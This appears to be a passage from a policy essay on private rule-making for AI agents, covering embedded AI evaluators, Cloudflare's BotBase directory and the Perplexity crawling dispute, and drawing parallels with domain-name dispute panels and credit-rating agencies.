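In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to give outside evaluators closer access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

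People with that kind of access could run the test for favouritism, or check whether the classifier on the server matches its documentation. Whether they will depends on what the agreements cover. Redactions may matter more for a classifier than for most subjects, because the examples that would prove a bias are likely to contain customers' private business. The assessors also depend on the companies for access, and the same few organisations are checking both rivals. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo, which tested Anthropic's classifier earlier in the year, has since become an assessor at OpenAI.

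Anthropic likened the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. METR has the advantage of being able to publish its findings, while bank examiners' findings usually stay confidential. But METR lacks a bank regulator's power to order changes, so it cannot make Anthropic correct a verdict, restore a rule or hear an appeal.

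## A network company: Cloudflare's directory of bots and agents

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks visitors the sites don't want. Many visitors are bots, programs that load pages automatically, and a growing number of these are AI agents. Cloudflare keeps a directory of bots and agents, labels each one by what it does, and lets site owners allow or block whole categories. This is the closest working example of public classification with decentralised enforcement, since one company supplies the labels and many separate site owners decide what to block. Unlike Anthropic's classifier in Claude Code, the directory covers agents from rival companies, and anyone can look up an entry.

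Cloudflare's directory labels bots rather than actions, so it falls short of a public classifier of conduct. Nobody can describe a planned purchase to it and ask whether an agent may go ahead. Software checks a bot's identity with fixed tests, machine-learning models score undeclared traffic, and Cloudflare's staff handle doubtful applications. The system is not known to be based on a language model.

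### How a bot gets its label

The directory, called BotBase, opened on 1 July 2026. The operator of a bot, meaning the company that runs it, applies through a form. As Laxman explains in *BotBase for Operators*, the form asks what the bot does, how it uses the pages it reads, and whether the operator or its customers decide where to send it. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* lists eleven kinds of behaviour, and one bot can have several. Three of them have a simple switch that every site owner can use:

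- Search means building an index of pages to answer questions later.
- Training means collecting pages to train an AI model.
- Agent means acting for a person in real time, as when ChatGPT fetches a page or Claude operates a browser.

An operator can also earn the label "Verified". To do so, it must prove its identity by signing its requests cryptographically, publishing the internet addresses it uses, or letting Cloudflare trace an address back to its domain. Its bot must also keep its request rate reasonable, not attack sites or get around their owners' wishes, and obey robots.txt, a text file listing the pages a site's owner wants bots to leave alone.

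Until July 2026, most sites let Verified bots in by default. In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker announced that the label would now only make a bot eligible, and that each site's settings for the bot's category would decide whether it gets in. Bots without the label are still blocked by default. A bot that reproduces pages in full can't be Verified, even if it identifies itself honestly. Publishers and AI companies disagree about what bots may do with a publisher's work, and Cloudflare settled that question for its own label in a blog post.

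Agents fit this scheme less well than crawlers, the bots that read large numbers of pages for one company. In August 2025 Cloudflare created a label for them, "signed agents". Lee's *The age of agents* says that a signed agent must generally take its directions from an end user, run on a service that signs its requests, and comply with Cloudflare's policy. Cloudflare now also marks each Verified entry as "direct" or "intermediary", and an intermediary is a service that many people can steer. A site may trust the service without trusting everyone who uses it. Cloudflare is experimenting with passing along information about the end user, so that a site can apply its rules to the party responsible. Until that works, thousands of users share one label, and a few of them could cause the service to lose it for everyone.

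### What the machines check

Cloudflare's staff used to review every application by hand against an internal rubric. By 2026, yearly submissions of new bots had grown about sevenfold since 2023, and on 28 August Cloudflare introduced an automated review. The software checks whether the bot duplicates one already in the directory, whether the name it gives to websites is specific enough to tell it apart from other bots, and whether its proof of identity works. A bot that passes can enter the directory at once. If something looks wrong, the software marks the problem and sends the application to a person.

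None of those three checks tests conduct. A new bot could pass them all before visiting any site, and the operator supplies the description of its behaviour. Cloudflare therefore needs a way to find out later whether that description was true. The trust bands in Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots*, published on 16 October 2026, are meant to provide one.

A trust band is a range that shows how consistently a Verified bot follows sites' rules. Cloudflare checks whether the bot obeys robots.txt and whether it slows down after a site returns the standard error for too many requests. *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the system already runs internally but customers can't use it yet. Cloudflare plans to publish the bands and later let each customer choose how low a bot's band can be before the site treats it differently,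 but it has given no date.

Both measures are specific rules in Hart's sense, because a bot either requested a page that robots.txt disallowed or it didn't. "Abuse" and "reasonable" request rates are less specific, and so far the trust bands leave most judgments about them to Cloudflare's staff.

Cloudflare uses a different system for undeclared bots. In *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, Lee and Elmore describe models that estimate how likely a request is to be automated, and a tool that tracks cursor movements throughout a visit. They also announced a detection model that will continuously adjust to new traffic. Customers would no longer have to upgrade to new versions, but they would also lose the ability to inspect or compare a fixed version.

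### The removal of Perplexity

Perplexity runs an AI search engine that reads web pages to answer questions. On 4 August 2025 Cloudflare publicly accused it of crawling sites that had refused it. Cloudflare said that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, Perplexity returned from changing IP addresses, using software that posed as Chrome on a Mac. Cloudflare also said that it had set up new websites, barred all bots from them, and asked Perplexity about their contents, and that Perplexity answered with details. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from the Verified list.

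Perplexity rejected the charge. It argued that its software fetches a page because a user has asked a question, so it acts for that user and shouldn't count as a crawler. It also said Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to it requests that came from Browserbase, a company that rents out browsers for software to use.

If Cloudflare described the test accurately, it is good evidence that Perplexity obtained pages it had been told not to access. It is weaker evidence of how often this happened, because the count depends on whether Cloudflare correctly identified whose traffic it was. Later the same month, Cloudflare named Browserbase among its first signed agents. A signature would make it less likely that Cloudflare mistakes one company's traffic for another's, although it identifies the browser service and not the customer using it.

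Perplexity's other argument raised the question of whether robots.txt, which website owners adopted to control crawlers, also binds software that fetches one page for one person. The file doesn't answer this, and people can reasonably disagree. By removing Perplexity, Cloudflare in effect ruled that it does, at least for software that hides its identity after a refusal. This meets most of the test for lawmaking by interpretation, because the text allowed more than one reading and other operators had good reason to treat the ruling as a rule. In 2026, Cloudflare gave Agent traffic its own switch, which returned part of the decision to site owners, who can now refuse crawlers and still admit agents.

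Sites that relied on Cloudflare's defaults had admitted Verified bots and blocked others, so losing Verified status could shut Perplexity's declared bots out of sites whose owners had never heard of the dispute. It is unclear how much traffic Perplexity lost.

Perplexity also had no independent body to appeal to. Cloudflare had gathered the evidence and announced the verdict itself. Cloudflare's current rules give examples of grounds for removal, including unpatched security holes and traffic that doesn't match the bot's stated purpose, but they set out no hearing or appeal. An operator can change its practice and apply again, but Cloudflare decides that application too. Since August 2026, rejected applicants have been able to see the reason and the steps that would fix it. Before then, operators had to email support to learn whether anyone had reviewed their application.

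### The defaults of 15 September 2026

Most site owners never deal with a case like Perplexity's. They meet Cloudflare's rules as settings that someone has already filled in.

On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare announced that websites joining after 15 September would, by default, block Training and Agent bots on pages with advertisements but allow Search bots. Lee and Becker reasoned that an advertisement shows the owner wants a person to see the page. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare's AI Crawler Rules Can Block Googlebot* (2026) reported that existing customers on the free plan would move to the same settings unless they had changed their own by the deadline. Anyone could opt out in the security settings.

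On the day itself, Lacsina's *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today* reported that these defaults were taking effect. But Cloudflare had already revised the plan. On 21 August, Lee's *Say it once* said that new customers who tick a box saying they earn money from advertising would start with Training set to "Disallow", while other new customers would start with no blocks. It announced no default block on agents for either group and did not repeat the plan to move existing free customers.

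The August version is probably the better guide to what new sites received, because it is Cloudflare's own later statement. If so, the default block on agents that several outlets reported never took effect in the form announced. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that when Cloudflare published its next change on 15 September, its settings documentation still carried the July wording on crawlers that combine search with training. An operator who checked the official page would have read a rule that no longer applied. Hadfield and Weingast's theory requires stable, clear labels, but Cloudflare's rules for some of the busiest bots on the web were neither stable nor clear for about two months.

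Either version shows how a default changes conduct without any site owner choosing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 new sites with advertisements join in a month and only 50 of their owners open the settings page. At most 50 sites will block agents if the default admits them, and at least 950 will if the default blocks them. The owners hold the same opinions in both cases, but an operator who finds 95% of new sites closed to its agent might well conclude that website owners dislike agents, and start paying for access or drop a feature.

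Few site owners seem to write such rules unprompted. In June 2024, according to the trade news site PPC Land, AI bots visited about 39% of the million most popular properties on Cloudflare's network, and only 2.98% blocked or challenged them. In July 2025, Cloudflare found a robots.txt file on 37% of its top 10,000 domains, and 7.8% of those files, or about 3% of the domains, barred OpenAI's training crawler.

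Far more owners accept a rule that someone else has written. Cloudflare (2025) reported that by September 2025 more than 3.8 million domains used its managed robots.txt service to refuse AI training. A year later, 17% of the sites on its network blocked training. These figures cover different groups of sites, so they don't show a trend, and growing anger at AI companies surely explains part of any rise. Still, many owners who wouldn't edit a text file adopted a ready-made setting.

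Cloudflare can change what its managed robots.txt service tells bots after site owners have adopted it. In July 2026 it added a new preference to the robots.txt files of everyone using the service, asking bots to index, excerpt and link back but not to reproduce whole pages. An earlier addition, in 2025, applied automatically to millions of domains, according to CircleID's *Cloudflare Challenges Google's AI Dominance With New Web Content Policy*. Cloudflare also updates the lists of bots. Under the newer synchronising tool, a site that refuses a category also refuses any bot that Cloudflare later adds to it, according to Rijo (2026) in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*. This is convenient, and may be the only practical way for a small site to keep up, but it means the owner agrees in advance to someone else's decisions, as with the inherited rule lists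 in Claude Code.

### An exception for Google, Apple and Microsoft

The hardest part of the July plan was its treatment of Google, Apple and Microsoft, which each use one bot to gather pages both for search results and for training AI models. Cloudflare had said that from September it would apply the strictest rule relevant to each bot, so if a site refused training, Cloudflare would block Google's crawler from it entirely. *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, observed that this rewarded companies that run separate crawlers, such as OpenAI, and penalized Google, Apple and Microsoft.

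The plan was alarming for site owners because most sites need search traffic. Among sites using Cloudflare, 17% blocked training, but fewer than 1% blocked search. Owners readily block a bot if they lose nothing immediately, but hardly ever if they would lose readers. Decentralised enforcement against Google's crawler was therefore likely to fail, however Cloudflare labelled it.

Cloudflare backed down in stages. In August it offered to spare combined crawlers if their operators respected a "no training" line in robots.txt, let sites opt out of AI summaries, reported which pages they had made available for training, and showed publicly that refusing training doesn't hurt a site's search results. On 15 September Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) introduced an "Accountable" designation, presented as a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft. According to Rijo, the Training switch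 now has four positions.

| Setting | Training-only crawlers (such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon) | The crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Admitted | Admitted |
| Disallow AI Training | Blocked | Admitted for search, with a request not to train |
| Block on pages with ads | Blocked on those pages | Blocked on those pages |
| Block | Blocked | Blocked, including for search |

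Under the second setting, Cloudflare blocks OpenAI's training crawler but relies on Google's word. OpenAI loses no search traffic, since it can send its separate search crawler. Cloudflare can see whether a bot requests a page, but it can't see what Google does with the page afterwards, and the reports that are supposed to show this come from Google. For these three companies, a label that was originally based on observed behaviour now rests partly on promises.

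Microsoft received the designation before it could fully keep the promise. Its crawler isn't due to read the new robots.txt rule until early 2027, so for some months it won't recognise the request from sites that choose "Disallow AI Training".

Cloudflare has itself criticised such arrangements. In a submission to Britain's competition authority, it objected that a proposed remedy left Google to define and carry out publishers' rights, although Google had "a vested interest in maintaining its data pipeline". Cloudflare wanted Google to be required to split its crawler, which it called "the only viable technical solution". The Accountable model does not require such a split. In Cloudflare's defence, it has no power to order one, and a promise with some public reporting gives site owners more than they had before.

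The companies being judged have since begun to write more of the rules themselves. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, by the end of October, the four companies had agreed to honour a single robots.txt instruction against training. Sites that refuse Microsoft's AI through two older page tags will lose that protection on 1 March 2027 unless they switch to the new instruction. Owners who miss the news will therefore lose a protection they chose deliberately.

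### Whom Cloudflare works for

Cloudflare's paying customers are mainly website owners, so it has more reason to be strict with all agents than an AI developer, which might be lenient with its own. When Cloudflare first let sites block AI crawlers by default in 2025, it published endorsements from publishers, including the head of the magazine company Condé Nast, who called its approach "a game-changer", while no operator of a small crawler had comparable standing.

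Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in blocking. In July 2025 it began testing Pay Per Crawl, which let sites charge AI companies for each page. A year later it shifted towards paying publishers when their work contributes to an AI system's answer. Both schemes require sites to be able to keep out crawlers that don't pay, so each new block makes the payment service more useful. This doesn't prove that Cloudflare sets its defaults to gain business, and the August revision, which left most new sites with no blocks, is evidence against it.

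Cloudflare also competes with some of the companies whose agents it classifies. It sells Browser Rendering, a service that lets software agents use a browser remotely, and it included that service in the signed-agents category from the start. The other first members were ChatGPT agent, Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block. Browserbase and Anchor Browser sell similar services, so they rely on a competitor to recognise their agents. Cloudflare did apply one distinction to its own product's disadvantage. Lee wrote that Browser Rendering doesn't qualify as a Verified bot, because its customers direct it, while a Cloudflare security scanner built on it does.

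Cloudflare also labels the bots of OpenAI, a partner. In July 2026 it began a pilot that gives OpenAI signals from across Cloudflare's network. Publishing the trust bands and the behaviour behind each one would help outsiders check whether Cloudflare applies its rules more leniently to partners than to other bot operators.

### Whether each site decides

Critics call Cloudflare a gatekeeper. They complain that a private company decides which agents count as honest across a large part of the web, and that a small developer has to register with it or be blocked. Cloudflare usually replies that it supplies information and tools, and that it is, in Laxman's words, "ultimately up to the individual site owner" what traffic to allow.

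The reply is partly true. Any site owner, on any plan, can change the three switches at any time and replace the automatic robots.txt file with their own. Large customers can also look up a single bot in BotBase and write a rule for that bot alone. An owner who thinks Cloudflare treated Perplexity unfairly can allow Perplexity on their site.

However, a site owner who sets the Agent switch doesn't decide what counts as an agent, whether an operator has been evasive, or which crawlers count as Accountable. Cloudflare also describes its influence differently when it addresses operators. Lee and Becker wrote that losing trusted status across the more than 20% of web domains behind Cloudflare is "a deterrent with teeth". The threat works because most owners of those domains will follow Cloudflare's label rather than weigh each case separately.

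One domain in five is a large share, but it leaves out most of the web and is well short of the 60% of shops that had to refuse in the earlier coordination example. Beyond those domains, Cloudflare has influence only if others choose to follow it, and they often don't. In July 2026 John Mueller, who speaks for Google to website owners, said that the extra signals Cloudflare adds to robots.txt have no effect on any crawler or language model. But the one-in-five figure understates the effect on an operator whose agent needs a particular site. An agent asked to book a room at one hotel can't book it on another hotel's website, so if the hotel uses Cloudflare, Cloudflare's label can stop the agent from doing its task.

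The reply would be much stronger if there were evidence that most owners had made a choice. Cloudflare could settle this by publishing how many sites keep its defaults, but it doesn't appear to have done so. The 17% that block training include owners who chose to and owners who accepted a preset, in unknown proportions. The remaining 83% may include online shops that want AI models to learn about their products, as Lee suggests some do, along with many owners who have never looked at the setting. This second group is probably large, since few owners wrote their own rules before the presets were introduced.

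Lee and Becker concede another part of the criticism, that the system may not extend beyond users who can accept being identifiable and that small sources of traffic need privacy. A student's homemade agent, or a researcher who doesn't want to reveal which sites a study is examining, has no good way to earn the label. These people aren't Cloudflare's customers, and site owners who never see their requests have no reason to ask for a different rule.

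The trust bands will test the reply again. Once customers can choose the lowest band of bot their site will accept, somebody will have to set the default for customers who never choose.

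## Private rulings that became law: domain-name disputes and credit ratings

Cloudflare began labeling AI agents only in 2025, so it is too early to know what its rulings will become, but two older private systems have run long enough to show what became of theirs. Private panels have decided since 1999 who may keep a disputed internet domain name, and US financial regulators have relied since 1975 on private rating agencies' opinions about bonds. The panels slowly became lawmakers by agreeing with each other, whereas the rating agencies did so when regulators wrote the agencies' opinions into rules.

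### How a registrant comes under the policy

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit based in California, oversees the domain name system. In 1999 it adopted the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP). The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, had designed the policy to deal with cybersquatting, which means registering a name that resembles someone else's trademark to profit from it.

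Nobody can register a .com name without accepting the policy. ICANN accredits registrars, the companies that sell names, on condition that they follow the policy, and each registrar must include it in its contract with every customer. A registrant therefore can't object later that the panel has no power to hear the case, as ICANN (2022) explains in a status report. The version of the policy that ICANN (2026) published with proposed amendments calls the procedure a "mandatory administrative proceeding".

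A trademark owner who files a complaint has to prove that the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to its mark, that the registrant has no rights or legitimate interests in the name, and that the registrant registered it and is using it in bad faith. The registrant has 20 days to answer, and the panel has 14 days to decide. The panel can order only the transfer or cancellation of the name. The registrar carries out the order because its contract with ICANN requires it to.

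The complainant chooses which organisation will hear the case. Of the five providers now approved, WIPO and an American company called Forum (formerly the National Arbitration Forum, or NAF) handle most cases. Unless one side asks for three panelists, the provider appoints one and the complainant pays the whole fee, typically around $1,400. A registrant who wants three panelists must pay half the larger fee, but gets a say in who they are.

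The complainant both picks and pays the provider, and usually wants the same outcome every time. Suppose, for illustration, that a name is worth $10,000 to a trademark owner, and that complainants win 70% of contested cases at one provider and 50% at another. Choosing the first is then worth an extra $2,000 on average, which is more than the filing fee. Even an honest provider would notice if complainants were choosing a competitor for this reason.

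### Geist's study and the replies to it

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, was among the first to count the results. His *ICANN domain name dispute process appears biased* (2001) covered all 3,094 decisions up to July 2001. Complainants won just over 83% of single-panelist cases but 60% of three-panelist cases. At NAF, six people decided 53% of the single-panelist cases (512 of 966), and complainants won 94% of those 512. WIPO gave none of its 1,629 single-panelist cases to either of two panelists regarded as sympathetic to registrants.

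Critics replied that Geist had mixed contested and uncontested cases. Many registrants never answer the complaint, often because they have no defence, so complainants would win more often at a provider with more of these cases even if it were unbiased. The objection was fair, and Geist answered it in *Domain dispute bias goes from bad to worse* (2002), an update covering 4,332 decisions. It found that registrants had failed to respond in 54% of cases, and that complainants won 94% of those. The differences between providers remained when contested cases were examined separately.

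| Complainants' win rate, to February 2002 | Registrant did not respond | Registrant responded |
|---|---|---|
| WIPO | 92% | 70% |
| NAF | 98% | 69% |
| eResolution | 79% | 50% |

Complainants also still won contested cases more often before one panelist (68%) than before three (46%). By then eResolution of Montreal, the smallest of the three providers in the table, had closed, which Geist blamed on competition from rivals that favoured complainants. The combined market share of WIPO and NAF had reached nearly 95%.

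A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that parties choose three panelists when they expect a close case or have a good defence, so those cases differ from the rest before anyone decides them. We would expect complainants to win fewer of them even if every panelist were neutral. Geist's figures can't separate this effect from the influence of whoever appoints the panel. His finding that six panelists decided half of NAF's cases doesn't depend on the comparison, though, and the concentration continued after the study. Geist (2010), in *Study on NAF Domain Name Dispute Resolution Finds Disproportionate Panelist Allocation*, reported a follow-up by the lawyer Zak Muscovitch, which found that one panelist had handled nearly 10% of NAF's almost 10,000 cases.

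Defenders of the system also point out that complainants may choose a provider for its speed, fees or reputation. Later figures give them some support. ICANN found that between 2013 and 2020 complainants won 75% of cases filed at WIPO and 83% at Forum, yet WIPO had the larger share of the market. Those percentages count withdrawn and settled cases as ones the complainant didn't win. WIPO has more such cases, and a rough adjustment for them brings both providers to about 92%. In the third quarter of 2025, complainants won 94.0% of decisions at WIPO and 97.4% at the Czech Arbitration Court, a smaller provider, according to Domain Name Wire's *UDRP decisions up 10% in Q3* (2025).

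That might mean that providers no longer compete by favouring complainants, or that the competition has already been settled. The provider with markedly different results closed in 2001, and a comparison among the survivors can't show how its closure affected their decisions.

Adjibi, Avgetidis and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Trust in Domain Name Disputes Practices*, used data from 90,153 English-language decisions to look for forum shopping, meaning the choice of a provider in order to win, by the law firms that file complaints. Of the 218 firms that moved all their business from one provider to another, 62 (28%) did so straight after a loss. Complainants lose only about 8% of decisions, so losing does seem to drive some firms away. Among 291 firms that kept alternating between providers, 169 were more likely to use a provider where they had won more often.

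The study's main estimate is that forum shopping may have affected a third of all disputes with a represented complainant. That is probably too high, because it counts every case that the 169 firms filed, and the average correlation between a firm's past success and its choice of provider was a modest 0.35. A firm might also do better at a provider because it knows the procedure there. But the study shows that the people choosing between providers pay attention to who wins.

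The providers' commercial decisions continue to favour the side that pays. In March 2026, WIPO announced a faster service that costs $4,000 instead of $1,500, with decisions within a month of filing (NIPC Branding, 2026). Panelists on a special roster decide these cases and receive $3,000 of the fee, compared with $1,000 under the ordinary schedule. Nothing suggests that the roster leans towards complainants, but complainants choose whether to buy the service, and its panelists have more to lose than ordinary panelists if complainants stop buying it.

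### How decisions without binding force became a code

The UDRP has no doctrine of precedent, so one panel's decision doesn't bind the next. But panels must publish their reasons, lawyers cite them in later cases, and a panelist who ignores them looks arbitrary. WIPO says panels "strive for consistency with prior decisions" because parties need to be able to anticipate the outcome. Hadfield and Weingast give a similar reason for having a single, stable source of labels.

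WIPO sped this up by writing the results down. Its staff read thousands of decisions, discuss them with panelists and publish an overview of the views most panels share. The first edition came out in 2005, and CircleID's *Dead Ends* (2019) describes how that edition and its successors of 2011 and 2017 both recorded the consensus and reinforced it. Version 3.1, released in 2026, covers 64 questions and refers to more than 1,400 decisions by nearly 300 panelists. WIPO says the overview doesn't bind anyone, but when announcing the new version it described the overview as "cited in nearly every UDRP pleading and decision".

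Much of the overview fills gaps in the policy. Panels must decide whether someone "registered" a name in bad faith, but the policy doesn't specify whether renewing a registration counts. Panels decided that a renewal by the same owner does not count as a new registration but that buying the name from someone else does. Anyone who buys an old name is therefore judged on their motives at the time of purchase, even if the first owner registered the name before the trademark existed.

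Other rulings stretch the text further. In 2000, the Australian phone company Telstra brought one of the earliest cases, against a registrant that had put nothing on its website. The policy requires that a name "is being used in bad faith", and a plain reader might say that an unused name isn't being used. The panel inferred from the fame of the mark that the registrant was targeting Telstra, and held that doing nothing could be a bad-faith use. Later panels followed this ruling, and "passive holding" became a doctrine with its own section in the overview.

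WIPO has also dropped a bad rule from the code. In 2009, the panel in the Octogen case held, in effect, that a registrant who later misused a name could count as having registered it in bad faith, even if the registration was innocent at the time. This reading leaves the word "registered" in the policy with almost no effect, but the 2011 overview gave it some standing. The Internet Commerce Association (ICA), which represents people who own and trade domain names, campaigned against it, and WIPO removed the guidance from the 2017 edition, as CircleID's *UDRP* (2017) records. A clear consensus has since formed that the Octogen reading did not fit the policy's text.

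WIPO treated a ruling against the text as a mistake and corrected it, as someone must if Hart's scoring game is to remain a game with rules. But ICANN, not WIPO, wrote the policy. ICANN can in principle overrule any line of decisions by rewriting the text, but an amendment requires a full policy process involving every interest group. ICANN started a two-phase review of trademark protections in 2016, and by December 2025 it still hadn't begun the phase that covers the UDRP. Hoadly's claim that the interpreter is the true lawgiver fits this case rather well, since ICANN, the nominal lawgiver, rarely amends the policy.

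A private group has meanwhile started preparing the reform. The *Final Report of the WIPO-ICA UDRP Review Project Team* (2025), by a team of panelists, lawyers and party representatives, proposes a summary of panel case law that would cover all providers and be developed outside ICANN's policy process. Commenters on the draft disagreed about whether the summary should bind panels or only guide them. If it did bind them, rules that began as the opinions of privately appointed lawyers would become the official text, drafted largely by people who work on these cases for a living. The draft drew 80 comments, but ordinary registrants, who usually have one case in a lifetime, had little reason to send one.

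### How often courts reopen a case

Under the policy, either side can go to court before or after the panel decides. A registrant who loses has ten business days to sue before the registrar transfers the name, and the suit puts the transfer on hold. US courts do not defer to the panel's decision. They hear the evidence afresh and apply American law, under which the registrant can win even if the panel applied the policy correctly.

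Registrants rarely use this safeguard, although it is unusually strong on paper. National Law Journal (2007) reported that lawsuits had halted only 32 transfer orders worldwide by July 2007, 24 of them because of US litigation, and that most of those transfers later went ahead. Levine, in *Challenging UDRP Awards in an ACPA Action*, estimates perhaps twenty successful challenges in about 94,000 transfer awards over 25 years, or roughly one in 4,700. Settlements would add a few more.

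Most losing registrants have no real defence, so the low number partly reflects correct decisions. But Levine, himself a panelist, says commentators have identified more errors than courts have corrected, and attributes the difference largely to cost. ICANN cites estimates of $20,000 for a very brief US lawsuit and up to $1 million for a complicated one, and few domain names are worth that much. Courts in some countries, including England, won't hear such a challenge.

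An internal appeal would be cheaper. Nominet, which runs the .uk domain, has one, and parties appealed 4 of its 237 decisions in 2024. The WIPO-ICA team unanimously supported the idea of an appeal for the UDRP but couldn't agree on whether appeal rulings should bind later panels. The UDRP's designers had rejected an appeals layer in 1999 because parties could go to court.

### Why private judges were not expected to make rules

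In *Adjudication as a Private Good* (1979), the economist William Landes and the legal scholar Richard Posner predicted that private judges would do very little rule-making. They distinguished between settling a dispute and explaining the decision in a way that tells other people what the rule is. The parties pay a private judge to settle their dispute, but the explanation mostly benefits strangers, including rival judges who can copy the reasoning for free.

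Landes and Posner thought that private judges might even prefer unclear rules, because clear ones prevent the disputes that judges earn their income from. And where both sides must agree on a judge, a judge with a clear rule would get no cases under it, because the side that knew it would lose would refuse. A vague standard gives both sides a chance of winning. A market in private judging should therefore settle many disputes but produce little usable law.

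The domain-name panels produced a great deal of precedent. The simplest explanation is that registrants accept the procedure when they buy a name and can't refuse the judge, while the complainant alone chooses where to bring the case. Landes and Posner argued that private judges avoid clear rules because both sides must consent to the judge, and a rule that favours one side would drive the other away. When only the complainant chooses, clear rules in the complainant's favour don't drive away business, and predictability becomes a selling point.

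Clear rules have not reduced the number of disputes either. WIPO (2026) counted more than 6,200 domain-name cases in 2025, its highest total yet. People who register names for fraud don't take the case law into account, and most never reply to the complaint.

The free-rider problem seems real, but WIPO is well placed to bear it. It issued about 56.5% of all UDRP decisions in the second quarter of 2026 (GigaLaw, 2026), so it gets much of the benefit of its own overview. It is also a public agency that wants the policy to last, whereas a company might have kept its research to itself. The WIPO-ICA team suggested that ICANN use registration fees to help pay for guidance and other things. One cent per registration or renewal would raise about $2 million a year.

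English royal courts are an older example of what happens when one side chooses the court. Daniel Klerman, in *Jurisdictional Competition and the Evolution of the Common Law* (2007), argued that royal judges, who earned fees from each case, competed for plaintiffs and shaped the law in the plaintiffs' favour until Parliament ended the fees in 1799. Those judges still made plenty of law, but competition led them to favour the side that chose the court.

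The operator of an AI agent could easily be in the registrant's position. If a bank picks the classifier and the operator must accept its verdict to do business, the classifier's owner has a strong incentive to write rules that are clear and that banks like.

### How regulators turned bond ratings into rules

A credit rating is an agency's opinion, expressed as a letter grade, of how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch issue most of them. American bank regulators began using ratings in the 1930s to limit what banks could buy. The system took its modern form in 1975, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, changed its rule on how much capital stockbrokers must hold. A broker could now hold less capital against a bond if at least two "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" had rated it investment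 grade, meaning in one of their top four categories.

The SEC didn't define "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". Its staff recognised the three large agencies and then admitted others slowly, by private letter. Regulators also used the category in other rules. Money-market funds could buy only highly rated short-term debt, and insurers had to hold more capital against bonds with low ratings. The agencies still described their grades as opinions and claimed in court the free-speech protection given to newspapers, even though a downgrade could now force a fund to sell.

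In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999), Frank Partnoy, a law professor who had sold derivatives on Wall Street, argued that issuers who paid for ratings were buying a "regulatory license", the right to sell a bond to institutions that otherwise couldn't hold it cheaply or at all. Investors learned little from the ratings, he argued, because bond prices usually moved first. This contradicted the usual account, in which agencies sell information and stay honest to protect their reputation for accuracy. An agency that sells regulatory licences can keep its customers even if its ratings are wrong for years.

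A later natural experiment supports him. A Canadian agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service, had already published ratings of many US companies when the SEC recognised it in 2003, so recognition gave investors no new information about those companies. But Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan found in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (2010) that a company's borrowing cost then fell by 0.39 percentage points for each notch by which Dominion rated it above the other agencies. On a $500 million bond, each notch saved nearly $2 million a year.

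Ratings do carry information, however. In 1982 Moody's split its broad grades into finer ones. The change reflected no news about the borrowers, and no rule depended on the new divisions. Doron Kliger and Oded Sarig, in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings* (2000), found that bond prices moved in line with the finer grades. A rating can both inform investors and serve as a licence, and this combination is dangerous for the public because the licence keeps its value even if the information gets worse.

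### The failure of 2008 and who was paying

Until about 1970, investors paid for ratings by subscription. The agencies then began charging bond issuers instead, which created a conflict of interest. This was tolerable for ordinary company bonds because no single issuer mattered much to an agency. But a few investment banks put together most of the bonds backed by home loans. They came back to the agencies every month and could ask several for a preliminary rating before paying for the one they liked.

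The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top grade, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Only six private-sector American companies had that grade in early 2010. Moody's revenue from rating such structured products rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, or 44% of the company's total. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. A Senate investigation also found in 2011 that rating agencies had cut more than 90% of the triple-A grades on subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007 to junk, meaning below investment grade.

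A bad housing forecast explains part of this, and many people who weren't paid by issuers made the same forecast. But competition seems to have made ratings worse in calmer markets too. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), found that as Fitch gained market share in an industry, the ratings of S&P and Moody's rose and predicted default less well. As with domain names, the customer chose the judge, and competition gave the customer more judges to choose from. Bond buyers, like domain-name registrants, had no say in the choice.

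The penalties for S&P and Moody's came late, and both companies remained dominant. S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the federal government and several states, and Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay almost $864 million.

### What removing the references achieved

Congress accepted much of Partnoy's argument. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered every federal agency to find where its rules relied on credit ratings and replace the ratings with another standard of creditworthiness. The agencies had a year for the review, but rewriting the rules took much longer. The SEC removed ratings from the 1975 capital rule at the end of 2013 and was still deleting references from another rule in 2023.

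Finding a replacement for the ratings was the hard part. Bank regulators kept the phrase "investment grade" but redefined it to mean that the borrower has an adequate capacity to repay. The bank now makes that judgement itself, and examiners can question it. The rating agencies lost their formal veto, but the new rule is vaguer, and the company it regulates is the first to interpret it.

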